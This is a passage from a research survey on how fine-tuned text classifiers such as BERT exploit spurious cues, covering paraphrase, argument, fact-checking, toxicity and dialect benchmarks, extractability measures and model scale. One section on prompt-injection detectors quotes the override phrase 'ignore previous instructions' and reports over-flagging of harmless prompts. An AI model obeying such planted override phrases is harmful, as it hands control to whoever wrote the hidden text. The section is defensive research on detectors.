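Word overlap also misleads classifiers that decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a common training set for this task, contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. Only about 1,000 pairs consist of the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases. QQP therefore has few examples that would teach a classifier that "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" are different requests.

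*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) presents a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words. A program swapped words or names of the same type within a real sentence, turning "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?", and a language model filtered out unnatural results. People then corrected or rejected the new sentences, and five people judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. The dataset includes only the pairs on which at least four of them agreed.

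BERT trained on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP's test set but 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Two other papers repeated the experiment and reported PAWS scores of 32.2% (*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, 2019) and 32.9% (*Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*, 2020). These scores are barely higher than the 31% or so that a classifier would get by always answering "paraphrase", since 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases.

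Zhang and colleagues then added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data. BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose to 85.0%, and its accuracy on QQP stayed at 90.5%. A much simpler classifier, which compares the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the two sentences, improved only from 29% to 30% on PAWS. It can barely represent word order across a whole sentence, so training on examples that depend on word order helps it little. BERT could already represent word order, but doing so had brought little benefit when it was trained on QQP alone.

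This agrees with McCoy and colleagues' explanation of the HANS results. The evidence is independent, since PAWS concerns a different task and starts from real questions instead of templates. It has the same limitation, though, because the 85% is for new pairs of the kind BERT had just been trained on. It doesn't measure how BERT would handle other kinds of misleading overlap.

### Choosing a warrant without the argument

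Some cues lie in just one of the texts. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this in a task where the classifier gets a claim and a reason, and has to choose which of two assumptions links them. The linking assumption is called a warrant. One example, with the reason reworded, looks like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly |
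| Reason | Nobody is forced to search with Google |
| Correct warrant | Other search engines don't redirect to Google |
| Wrong warrant | All other search engines redirect to Google |

The argument reasoning comprehension task seems to require reasoning and knowledge of the world. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, reported that simple models did poorly and concluded that looking at words or phrases was not enough to solve the task. But the larger version of BERT reached 77% in the best of 20 training runs, three percentage points below the average for people without training in the task.

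Niven and Kao looked for words that give the answer away. For each word, they measured its coverage, the share of examples in which it appears in only one of the two warrants, and its productivity, how often that warrant is the correct one. The strongest cue was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. If a classifier chose the warrant with "not" whenever it could, and guessed otherwise, its accuracy over the whole dataset would be

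$$0.64 \times 0.61 + 0.36 \times 0.5 \approx 0.57$$

That is far below BERT's 77%. In the test set alone, "not" was almost useless as a cue, with a productivity of 52%. If BERT's score came from cues, BERT must have combined many of them. Niven and Kao found that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did, and they suspect it had learned when to ignore the word in favour of subtler patterns.

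To measure the combined effect of the cues, Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone. Without a claim or a reason there is no argument to complete, but the best run still scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. Niven and Kao add these two gains to the 71% and conclude that cues account for all of BERT's 77% on the full input. This sum is not very convincing, because it uses the best of many runs and the gains may not be additive. In the median run, BERT did worse with the reason and warrants (57%) than with the warrants alone (68%).

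Their other test is much stronger. They negated each claim, which makes the other warrant correct. For the negated claim "Google is a harmful monopoly", the correct warrant is "All other search engines redirect to Google". They tested on the original and negated versions together. A rule based only on the warrants gives the same answer for both versions, so it is right exactly once per pair and scores 50%. BERT, trained on the original data, averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

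Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That seems right for these models, but the training set had only 1,210 examples, so the result is little evidence of what BERT could learn from a larger dataset without the cues.

### Checking facts without the evidence

In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the classifier receives a claim and evidence from Wikipedia, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone. It scored 61.7%, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer, and was only about eight points behind a leading system that used the evidence.

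Part of the explanation is that people wrote the false claims by altering true ones, often adding a negative phrase. In the training data, 83% of occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims, as are 90% of "yet to" and 88% of "failed to". The percentages are similar or higher in the development set, which researchers used for testing.

A model may also recognise some false claims by using facts learned in pre-training rather than a shortcut. BERT's pre-training data, for example, included Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues tested this possibility with an older model that represents each word by a vector. Given only the claims, it scored 57.3% with vectors learned from a large collection of text and 54.1% with random vectors, which carry no knowledge of the world. Knowledge therefore helped that model only a little, but they didn't run the comparison on BERT, which has learned more facts.

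To test models that do receive the evidence, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each of 239 original pairs, so that combining them gives four pairs. This is one of their examples, with the evidence shortened:

| | Evidence: he joined Plato's Academy in Athens | Evidence: he never visited Athens |
|---|---|---|
| "Aristotle spent time in Athens." | Supported (original pair) | Refuted |
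| "Aristotle did not visit Athens." | Refuted | Supported |

In the new pairs, each claim is supported once and refuted once, so the phrase "did not" no longer predicts the label. BERT's accuracy was 86.2% on the supported and refuted claims in the development set and 58.3% on the new pairs. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) repeated the comparison and got 85.6% and 55.1%.

BERT's score of 58% suggests that it used the evidence, though not reliably. A classifier that ignored the evidence but got the original pair right would score only 33% on the three new pairs, which exclude the original. It would get the original claim wrong when the evidence changed, and would get the new claim right in one of its two pairs. Some of BERT's errors may also have come from prior knowledge instead of phrases like "did not", because the invented evidence often contradicts the facts. A model that had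 learned from Wikipedia that Aristotle lived in Athens might stick to that answer.

Later results with RoBERTa also show that a high score from the claim alone doesn't mean a model ignores the evidence when it has it. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa scored 61.5% on FEVER from the claim alone and 88.9% with the evidence. The claim-only score measures how much the claims reveal about the labels, but a test like Schuster and colleagues' is needed to measure how far the 88.9% depends on that information.

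### Names in film reviews

Researchers have to work with the words when the input is a single text, because it has no second half to hide or swap. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a sentiment classifier on 10,662 sentences from film reviews. They used logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word in a sentence, so the weights show directly how the classifier uses each word. "Spielberg" had a large positive weight, because critics tend to like Steven Spielberg's films. "Seagal", for the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal, had a more negative weight than "failure".

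To separate names like "Spielberg" from words that express an opinion, Wang and Culotta searched the data for sentences with a different word in a similar context, using BERT's vectors to measure the similarity. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive review and "it's rare to see a movie that" from a negative one, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. But "smoothly under the direction of Spielberg" and "it works under the direction of Kevin" are both positive, so the name probably doesn't.

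Wang and Culotta also asked annotators to judge the words with the largest weights. In the film reviews, the annotators called 90 words spurious and 174 genuine. Wang and Culotta then divided the test sentences into those where a spurious word pointed to the correct label and those where it pointed to the wrong one, such as negative sentences containing "Spielberg". Removing the spurious words from the classifier improved its performance on the misleading sentences by up to 20%, but reduced it by about 20% on the others. Overall performance fell because there were fewer misleading sentences.

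This classifier was not a fine-tuned encoder, so the experiment mainly shows that such names appear in ordinary reviews and are useful enough for a model to learn. The closest evidence for a pre-trained model is Eshuijs and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, which used planted names.

### Identity terms in toxicity detection

Websites use toxicity classifiers to find comments rude or abusive enough to drive people out of a discussion. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied one trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". Words like "gay" appeared disproportionately often in the toxic comments in the training data, since people often aim abuse at particular groups.

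An ordinary test set contains the same imbalance, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Before BERT was released, Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote a synthetic test set around common identity terms to compare the classifier's errors on different groups.

The best-known test of the same problem on fine-tuned encoders uses CivilComments, a collection of comments on online articles. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for testing models on unfamiliar data, has 450,000 comments. At least ten crowd workers judged whether each one was toxic. Crowd workers also marked whether it mentioned any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White.

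The test uses 16 groups, one for the toxic and one for the non-toxic comments that mention each identity. If *A*_g is a classifier's accuracy on group *g*, then

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} A_g$$

Splitting each identity by label matters because a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. A classifier might be 80% accurate on comments mentioning Muslims and on comments mentioning Christians, but wrongly flag harmless comments in one case and miss abuse in the other. The groups overlap, since a comment can mention several identities, and comments that mention none count only toward the average.

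DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had an average accuracy of 92.2% with ordinary fine-tuning but only 56.0% on its worst group, according to *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022). The average hides this 36-point gap, but the gap doesn't measure reliance on identity terms. If toxic comments are rare in the training data, a classifier may miss many of them no matter whom they mention, and all the toxic groups will have low accuracy. One could distinguish these explanations by comparing each group with comments that have the same label but mention no identity, or by changing only the identity term and seeing whether the prediction changes. *WILDS* makes a safer inference from a small gap, that a classifier whose worst group does nearly as well as the average is not associating an identity with toxicity.

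### Dialect

CivilComments records which groups a comment mentions, but not who wrote it. A classifier can also be unfair to a group of people because of the way they write. In 2019, researchers compared the scores that Perspective API, Google's public toxicity detector, gave to sentences in African American English and to their equivalents in mainstream English. The detector gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, although in African American English the sentence is an inoffensive way of saying "I saw him yesterday".

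"Ass" is a swear word in other contexts, so this one sentence can't show whether the detector was reacting to the dialect as a whole or to a single word. Either way, models trained on data with this association flag more of what Black authors write, and a moderation system that removes flagged comments silences some of the people it should protect.

Dialect is harder to test than an identity term. Someone can replace "gay" with "straight" in a sentence without changing anything else, but changing the dialect may mean changing vocabulary, spelling and grammar together. The person rewriting it also has to know both dialects well enough to judge that the two versions are equally inoffensive.

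### Attack words in harmless prompts

A more recent case involves prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions such as "ignore previous instructions" in text that a large language model will read. Several companies offer small classifiers that screen text for these attacks before it reaches the model. Some, including those from Deepset and ProtectAI, are fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, another encoder related to BERT.

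Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, suspected that these detectors were reacting to individual words. They compared how common each word is in attacks and in harmless prompts, and kept 113 words typical of attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words. People checked the sentences, and the resulting test set, NotInject, had 339 of them. A typical harmless use is "ignore" in "Can I ignore this warning", asked about code.

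The table gives the percentage of harmless texts that each detector wrongly flagged, first for ordinary texts from other benchmarks and then for NotInject.

| Detector | Ordinary harmless texts | NotInject |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 73.2 | 99.1 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 94.7 |
| Fmops | 65.4 | 94.4 |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8 | 43.4 |

PromptGuard let through only three of the 339 NotInject sentences, which are harmless but contain words common in attacks. But it also flagged most ordinary harmless texts, as did the Deepset and Fmops detectors, so attack words explain only part of their false alarms. ProtectAIv2 gives the clearest evidence of the shortcut, since its false alarm rate was three times as high on NotInject as on ordinary texts. Even so, the ordinary texts differ from NotInject in more than the attack words. Replacing attack words such as "ignore" in each NotInject sentence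 and running the detector again would have been a more direct test.

Li and Liu also trained their own DeBERTa detector and found that extra attack examples could make the problem worse. They added 435 examples to cover formats such as emails and spreadsheets, which were rare in their training data. False alarms fell from 21% to 19% on ordinary harmless texts but rose from 25% to 36% on NotInject.

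They also checked this kind of model by giving it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token the model flags is one it associates too strongly with attacks. This method needs no test sentences or list of suspected words, but it can't find cues made up of several words.

*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the same paper, reports the same problem. *CAPTURE* (2025), which introduced a different benchmark, also found excessive false alarms on harmless text.

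The word "ignore" can be part of what makes a text an attack, so a detector shouldn't disregard it. In this respect, it is more like "nobody" in natural language inference than like an actor's name. It is wrong to flag a text for the word alone, regardless of what the writer wants ignored.

### Which tests caught which cues

These cases involve four kinds of cue, and no single test would have found them all.

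| Kind of cue | Examples | Tests that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Single word or phrase | "Not" in a warrant, "failed to" in a claim, "ignore" in a prompt | Hiding part of the input, balancing the cue across labels, harmless sentences containing the word |
| Relation between two texts | Word overlap | HANS and PAWS, where the overlap is misleading |
| Topic or group mention | A director's name, "gay" | Inspecting word weights, synthetic sentences, separate accuracy for each group |
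| Style | Dialect | Sentences with the same meaning in two dialects |

By hiding part of the input, researchers can find a shortcut without guessing the cue beforehand. Schuster and colleagues found that FEVER's claims alone gave away the answer, then looked for the phrases responsible. But this test can't reveal word overlap, which depends on both texts. McCoy and colleagues had to suspect that cue first and then write sentences to test for it.

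HANS has the opposite limitation, because its templates were not designed to test whether a model treats "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction. A perfect score means the model handles 30 kinds of misleading overlap, and BERT achieved it after training on examples of all 30.

The main obstacle to detecting shortcuts based on group mentions is labelling, because accuracy by group can only reveal a problem with a group that somebody has marked in the data. For example, the eight identities in the CivilComments test don't include age or disability, so a classifier could treat mentions of either as toxic without lowering any of the 16 accuracies, unless the same comments also mentioned one of the eight.

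Style is the least thoroughly tested of these shortcuts. It is spread across a whole text, so researchers can't isolate it by counting, hiding or replacing a single word. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), which sorts shortcuts in text into occurrence, style and concept, avoids this problem by deliberately creating the correlation. In one of its datasets, the writing style of a particular author, such as Shakespeare, is correlated with particular labels, and the strength of the correlation is adjustable. This kind of experiment can show that a classifier is able to learn a style shortcut, but finding out whether a deployed classifier has learned one from ordinary data still requires people to rewrite real texts without changing their meaning.

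## What pre-training contributes, and whether larger models rely less on shortcuts

BERT learns from the labelled examples used in fine-tuning that the word "nobody" goes with contradictions, because its pre-training data contains no NLI labels. But those examples don't fully determine which shortcuts a classifier learns. In the *UNMASK* experiments, BERT used three cues that RoBERTa didn't use, although both had learned from data with the same correlations.

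A classifier can inherit a shortcut from its encoder in two ways. Pre-training can make a cue easy to read from the encoder's vectors, so that fine-tuning quickly picks up the cue if it predicts the label. Pre-training can also pass on an association from its own data. For example, if the web pages used for pre-training often use "gay" as an insult, a toxicity classifier may treat the word as toxic even if it never appears in the fine-tuning comments.

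### Measuring how easy a cue is to read

Probes can identify who did what to whom in a sentence from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy, yet the fine-tuned classifier relied on word overlap when tested on HANS. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, suggest that a classifier's use of a feature depends on how easy that feature is to extract compared with another, as well as on whether a probe can extract it at all.

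A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how easily a feature can be extracted. A probe can memorise its training examples, as *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) points out. Probes for two features can also reach the same accuracy even though one needs far more training than the other. Lovering and colleagues therefore use minimum description length (MDL), which *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) introduced to measure both a probe's quality and the effort needed to achieve it.

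Imagine that two people have the same sentences and the same encoder, but only one of them knows which sentences have a certain feature. She sends the other person these yes-or-no labels in blocks, using as few bits as possible. The first block costs one bit per label. Both people then train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the classifier gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so confident correct predictions are nearly free and confident errors are expensive. With *N* sentences, of which *n*₁ are in the first block, the total is

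$$\text{MDL} = n_1 + \sum_{i=n_1+1}^{N} -\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where *p*ᵢ comes from the classifier trained on all the blocks before the one that contains sentence *i*.

Suppose there are 1,000 sentences and the first block has 10. For an easy feature, such as whether the sentence contains "dog", the probe might already give each correct label a probability of 0.99 after that block. The other 990 labels would take 0.0145 bits each, for a total of about 24 bits including 10 for the first block. For a harder feature, such as whether "dog" is the subject of "run", the probe might give each correct label a probability of 0.5 until it has 500 labels and 0.99 after that, for a total of about 507 bits. A probe trained on all the data would be equally accurate on both features, but the description lengths differ by a factor of about 20.

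### Ease of reading against counterexamples

Lovering and colleagues study a simplified task with two features. The target feature settles the label, and the spurious cue accompanies it in training. They start with training examples that have either both features or neither, so a classifier could use either one. Then they replace some of these with counterexamples, which have the cue without the target feature. They predict that a classifier will need fewer counterexamples when the ratio

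$$\frac{\text{MDL}(\text{spurious cue})}{\text{MDL}(\text{target feature})}$$

is higher, that is, when the target feature is easier to read relative to the cue.

They first tested this on sequences of ten numbers with a small network that had no pre-training. The spurious cue was the presence of the number 2, which took about 400 bits to encode over 200,000 sequences. The target features varied in difficulty.

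| Target feature | Description length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 176 |
| Some two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 398 |

The last two features exceed the 200,000 bits needed to send every label uncompressed because the classifiers overfitted when they had little data. When the target was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples to the cue, but when the target was that the first and last numbers matched, it kept using the cue even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

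In their experiments on pre-trained models, Lovering and colleagues used 20 sets of generated English sentences and had the models classify each sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical. In one set, the target feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the cue was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both. Changing "wound" to "wounds" gives a counterexample, because it makes the sentence ungrammatical but keeps the singular noun "lawyer" before the verb. For each set, they found the lowest share of counterexamples at which a fine-tuned model classified almost perfectly.

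The easier the target feature was to read relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 (a model that turns one text into another) and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target feature was easier to read than the cue, models learned to use it even without counterexamples. BERT and T5 could learn every target feature when there was no competing cue, so the competing cues caused their failures.

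This supports the idea that readability is relative, but the way Lovering and colleagues measured ease of reading makes the result less striking. They computed the description lengths by training the whole model instead of a probe on frozen vectors. For the English sentences, they also measured the ease of the target feature by how quickly the model learned to tell counterexamples from sentences with both features. The model has to learn much the same distinction in the main experiment, so we should expect some correlation. For RoBERTa, the ease of reading the cue alone predicted the need for counterexamples almost as well as the ratio did (−0.73). Lovering and colleagues also say that they haven't shown that ease of reading causes a model to use a feature. Showing this would require changing the ease and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

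Other researchers have built on this idea. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) treats probing as a way to measure what a representation makes easy to learn. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models fine-tuned with rewards instead of labels.

### How much pre-training text it takes

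If pre-training determines which features a classifier can easily extract, more pre-training might change which features it relies on. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this by pre-training RoBERTa from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these models with the public version of RoBERTa, whose pre-training data they estimate at 30 billion words.

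Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks in which a linguistic feature and a surface feature both predicted the label perfectly. One linguistic feature was whether the main verb ends in "-ing", as in "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not "Cats who are eating mice purr". The surface features were simple properties such as length, capitalisation or the presence of "the". In the test sentences, the two features predicted different labels, so the model's answers showed which one it had learned to use. They scored this preference from −1 (always the surface feature) to 1 (always the linguistic feature).

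Warstadt and colleagues also tested whether each model could learn each feature when nothing competed with it. Most models could, even with little pre-training, although two of the four linguistic features required 100 million words of pre-training text. Preferring the linguistic features took far more text. Only the public RoBERTa had any consistent preference for them, and it still often relied on the surface feature. The researchers then replaced up to 1% of the training examples with ones that fitted only the linguistic feature.

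| Words of pre-training text | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The switch was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly switched with none |

The training sets had about 10,000 examples, so 0.1% is ten sentences. In one task, ten were enough for the public RoBERTa to use irregular past-tense verbs instead of capitalisation, while the models pre-trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

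The preferences also depended on the cue. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly preferred capitalisation to any linguistic feature. Only the public RoBERTa usually ignored the word "the" even when that word predicted the label perfectly.

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model first learns to represent linguistic features and only much later comes to prefer them. Lovering and colleagues' work suggests a slightly different explanation, that the preference might change because the features become easier to extract. A model can pass the check on a feature that is still much harder for it to extract than a surface cue. The comparison with the public RoBERTa is imperfect, because that model was larger than some of the others and its pre-training data included news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia. But the trend from 1 million to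 1 billion words doesn't depend on that comparison.

### Why a few counterexamples help pre-trained models

Real datasets usually contain some counterexamples. MNLI has a few pairs in which the premise contains all the hypothesis's words but doesn't entail it. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) asked whether pre-trained models do better on challenge sets because they learn more from such pairs. They fine-tuned models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, and fine-tuned models on Quora Question Pairs (QQP) and tested them on PAWS. The figures are accuracy percentages, averaged over five runs.

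| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without pre-training | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT, smaller | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT, larger | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

To find out where the gains on HANS came from, Tu and colleagues sorted MNLI's non-entailed pairs by word overlap and removed those with the most. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models did about as badly as models without pre-training. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect. Pre-training had therefore made the models better at learning from the few training pairs with misleading overlap, but had not taught them to handle such overlap by itself.

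Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailed pairs with complete overlap in MNLI, while McCoy and colleagues counted 261. But 6.4% of the training set is about 25,000 pairs, so the models were probably also learning from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

The models took longer to learn from these pairs than from the rest. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. Tu and colleagues used up to 20 passes, which helps explain why their smaller BERT scored 62.5% on HANS, compared with 54% for McCoy and colleagues' model. A developer who stops training when ordinary test accuracy levels off would miss this improvement.

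PAWS is harder than HANS, and pre-training brought little or no improvement on it, even though QQP contains 247 pairs of the kind it tests. Tu and colleagues think the models needed more examples because PAWS sentences are longer (21 words on average, compared with nine in HANS) and grammatically more complex. When they trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. This fits Lovering and colleagues' account, in which a target feature that is harder to extract requires more counterexamples.

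### Associations from the pre-training text

Encoders also absorb stereotypes from their pre-training text. For example, RoBERTa tends to rate "she" as more likely than "he" in sentences like "___ is a nurse". Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether such associations explain unfair classifications after fine-tuning. They used two tasks, predicting occupations from the *Bias in Bios* biographies with the pronouns removed and detecting toxicity in Wikipedia comments.

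Changing the encoder had little effect on the occupation classifier's gender gaps. RoBERTa with no pre-training had nearly the same pattern of gaps across occupations as the pre-trained version, with a correlation of 0.93. Steed and colleagues also applied a method that removes gender-related directions from the encoder's vectors. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography originally used "he" as one whose biography originally used "she", however strongly they applied the method.

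They then used regression to compare the influence of the encoder with that of the fine-tuning data:

$$\log R_{m,y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 U_{m,y,s} + \beta_2 \pi_y + f_s + c_m$$

Here *R* is the rate at which the classifier, using version *m* of the encoder, correctly identifies women in occupation *y* as belonging to it, divided by the same rate for men. *U* is the encoder's preference for "she" over "he" in a test sentence *s* about that occupation, and *π* is the share of women among the occupation's biographies in the fine-tuning data. Steed and colleagues infer gender from pronouns because the dataset doesn't record how people describe their own gender. The last two terms adjust for differences between test sentences and between versions of the encoder.

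A 10% increase in the share of women was associated with a 6.5% increase in *R*. Reducing the encoder's preference by about as much as the debiasing method did for nurses was associated with a change in *R* of only 0.5%. The encoder mattered somewhat more for toxicity. A typical difference in how negatively it treated an identity term was associated with 3.7% more false alarms, and a 10% increase in the share of toxic mentions was associated with 6.3% more.

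Balancing the fine-tuning data, the fix this suggests, also failed. Equalising the numbers of men and women in each occupation left the gaps almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.94 between the gaps before and after. So the classifier does not learn from the share of women itself, even though that share predicts the gap. Steed and colleagues think the share stands in for other differences in the data, such as the contexts in which words appear.

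The toxicity task has the clearest case of an association passing from pre-training into a classifier. Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data. Without pre-training, the resulting classifier's false alarms no longer followed the original pattern (a correlation of 0.09). With pre-training they still did (0.93), and the classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. Pre-training probably gave "gay" a vector similar to those of insults, because people online often use it as one. Fine-tuning then taught the classifier that insults are toxic, and the classifier extended this to "gay", so even here the link to the label came indirectly from fine-tuning.

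Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) argue in *How Far Can It Go?* that Steed and colleagues' test of the encoder's stereotypes may have overstated how much bias was removed by the debiasing method they used, because the method changes only the encoder's output, while the test depends on its inner layers. This criticism doesn't affect the comparison with an encoder that had no pre-training.

Tokpo and colleagues tried three ways of debiasing the larger BERT before fine-tuning it on biographies. Context-debias retrains the encoder so that its vectors for words like "nurse" are unrelated to those for words like "she". Sent-debias subtracts gender-related directions from the encoder's output. The third method pre-trains on text in which a program has swapped the gendered words. They compared these with two changes to the fine-tuning data: deleting gendered words and names, and adding a copy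 of each biography with the genders swapped. The table gives the gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted their occupation correctly, and how much swapping the genders in a test biography changed its predicted probabilities.

| Encoder | Fine-tuning data | Recognition gap | Change after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| Context-debias | Original | 0.140 | 0.051 |
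| Sent-debias | Original | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Swapped pre-training text | Original | 0.132 | 0.047 |
| Original | Gendered words deleted | 0.125 | 0.033 |
| Original | Swapped copies added | 0.122 | 0.008 |
| Swapped pre-training text | Swapped copies added | 0.116 | 0.007 |

Debiasing the encoder alone barely changed the recognition gap. Tokpo and colleagues conclude that changing the fine-tuning data works better, but the evidence for this gap is weak because the largest improvement is 0.019 and the margins of error are 0.02 to 0.03. The differences in the last column are much clearer. Adding swapped copies nearly eliminated the classifier's reliance on explicitly gendered words, but most of the recognition gap remained. One possible explanation is that other words in the biographies also indicate gender, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found.

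Tokpo and colleagues also used a probe to test how much gender information the debiased encoders kept. They trained it to tell vectors for words like "she" from those for words like "he", then tested it on stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". It assigned the stereotypical gender to 78% of these words with the original BERT and 76% after Sent-debias. The probe was much less confident after debiasing, but a classifier could still learn to use the remaining gender information.

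Changing the encoder can work better when done during an earlier fine-tuning step. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) report in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that a model fine-tuned with debiasing on one task can keep some of the benefit when it is fine-tuned again for another.

### Larger models

On HANS, larger encoders relied less on word overlap. Tu and colleagues found that the larger BERT, with three times as many parameters as the smaller one and the same pre-training text, scored nine points higher. The smaller RoBERTa, pre-trained on ten times as much text, beat the BERT of the same size by 12 points, though its training procedure also differed in other ways. The larger RoBERTa scored 77%, which is less impressive than it looks because word overlap gives the right answer for half the pairs in HANS. If RoBERTa got nearly all of those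 right, as BERT did, it was right on only about 54% of the others.

The gains also don't extend to every cue. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* compares BERT with three fine-tuned large language models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. Five of its 12 tests use Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars. In one, a program added "honestly" or a synonym to none of the one-star training reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews and so on, up to all the five-star reviews. The test reviews reversed these proportions. Other tests did the same with mentions of a country instead of a city, formal instead of casual wording, and the style of Shakespeare instead of Hemingway. On a separate set of beer reviews, the models rated how the beer felt in the mouth, and the misleading cue was an opinion about its smell.

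The table shows how far each model's F1 score, averaged over the labels and multiplied by 100, fell when the correlation was reversed.

| Cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" or a synonym | 20.3 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
| Country or city | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Formal or casual | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Author's style | 33.4 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 8.4 |
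| Opinion of the smell | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

The Llama models usually lost less than BERT, but the larger Llama 2 lost more than the smaller one in every row. Llama 3 was barely affected by the inserted words and places, yet it relied on formality and on the opinion of the smell slightly more than BERT did. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* suggests that better models may also be better at picking up subtle cues. That would fit Lovering and colleagues' account, since pre-training that makes meaning easier to extract may do the same for style. On an emotion dataset where author style was again the cue, all three Llama models lost more than 30 points.

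Poor fine-tuning could explain part of Llama 2's apparent robustness, though, which weakens the comparison by size. On the country-or-city reviews, before the correlation was reversed, BERT scored 65 and the two Llama 2 models only 46 and 43. A model that has learned the task poorly may also have learned the cue poorly. The 13-billion-parameter model also lost 56 points when the cue was the single word "honestly", but the drop wasn't statistically significant, which suggests its results were unstable.

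The benchmark also includes three training methods for making models robust. Each relied on the cue less than BERT did in some tests, but not in all. One method, which first selects the sentences that seem relevant to the label, lost only 0.4 points on countries and cities, because that cue was confined to a single sentence. It lost more than BERT on formality (32 points) and author style (36 points), because style runs through every sentence.

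Language models can also use misleading cues without fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* cites two experiments from 2023 on models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. In one, the models tended to use spurious correlations in those examples. In the other, GPT-3 tended to sort texts by sentiment instead of topic.

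### Models that generate the text

BERT estimates the probability of each label given the text. A generative classifier instead estimates how probable the text would be under each label, and picks the label that makes it most probable:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

GPT-2 can act as a generative classifier if it is trained with the label before each text. Li, Kumar and Pathak argued in 2025, mainly from experiments on images, that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues found the opposite for text in *Generative vs Discriminative?* (2026).

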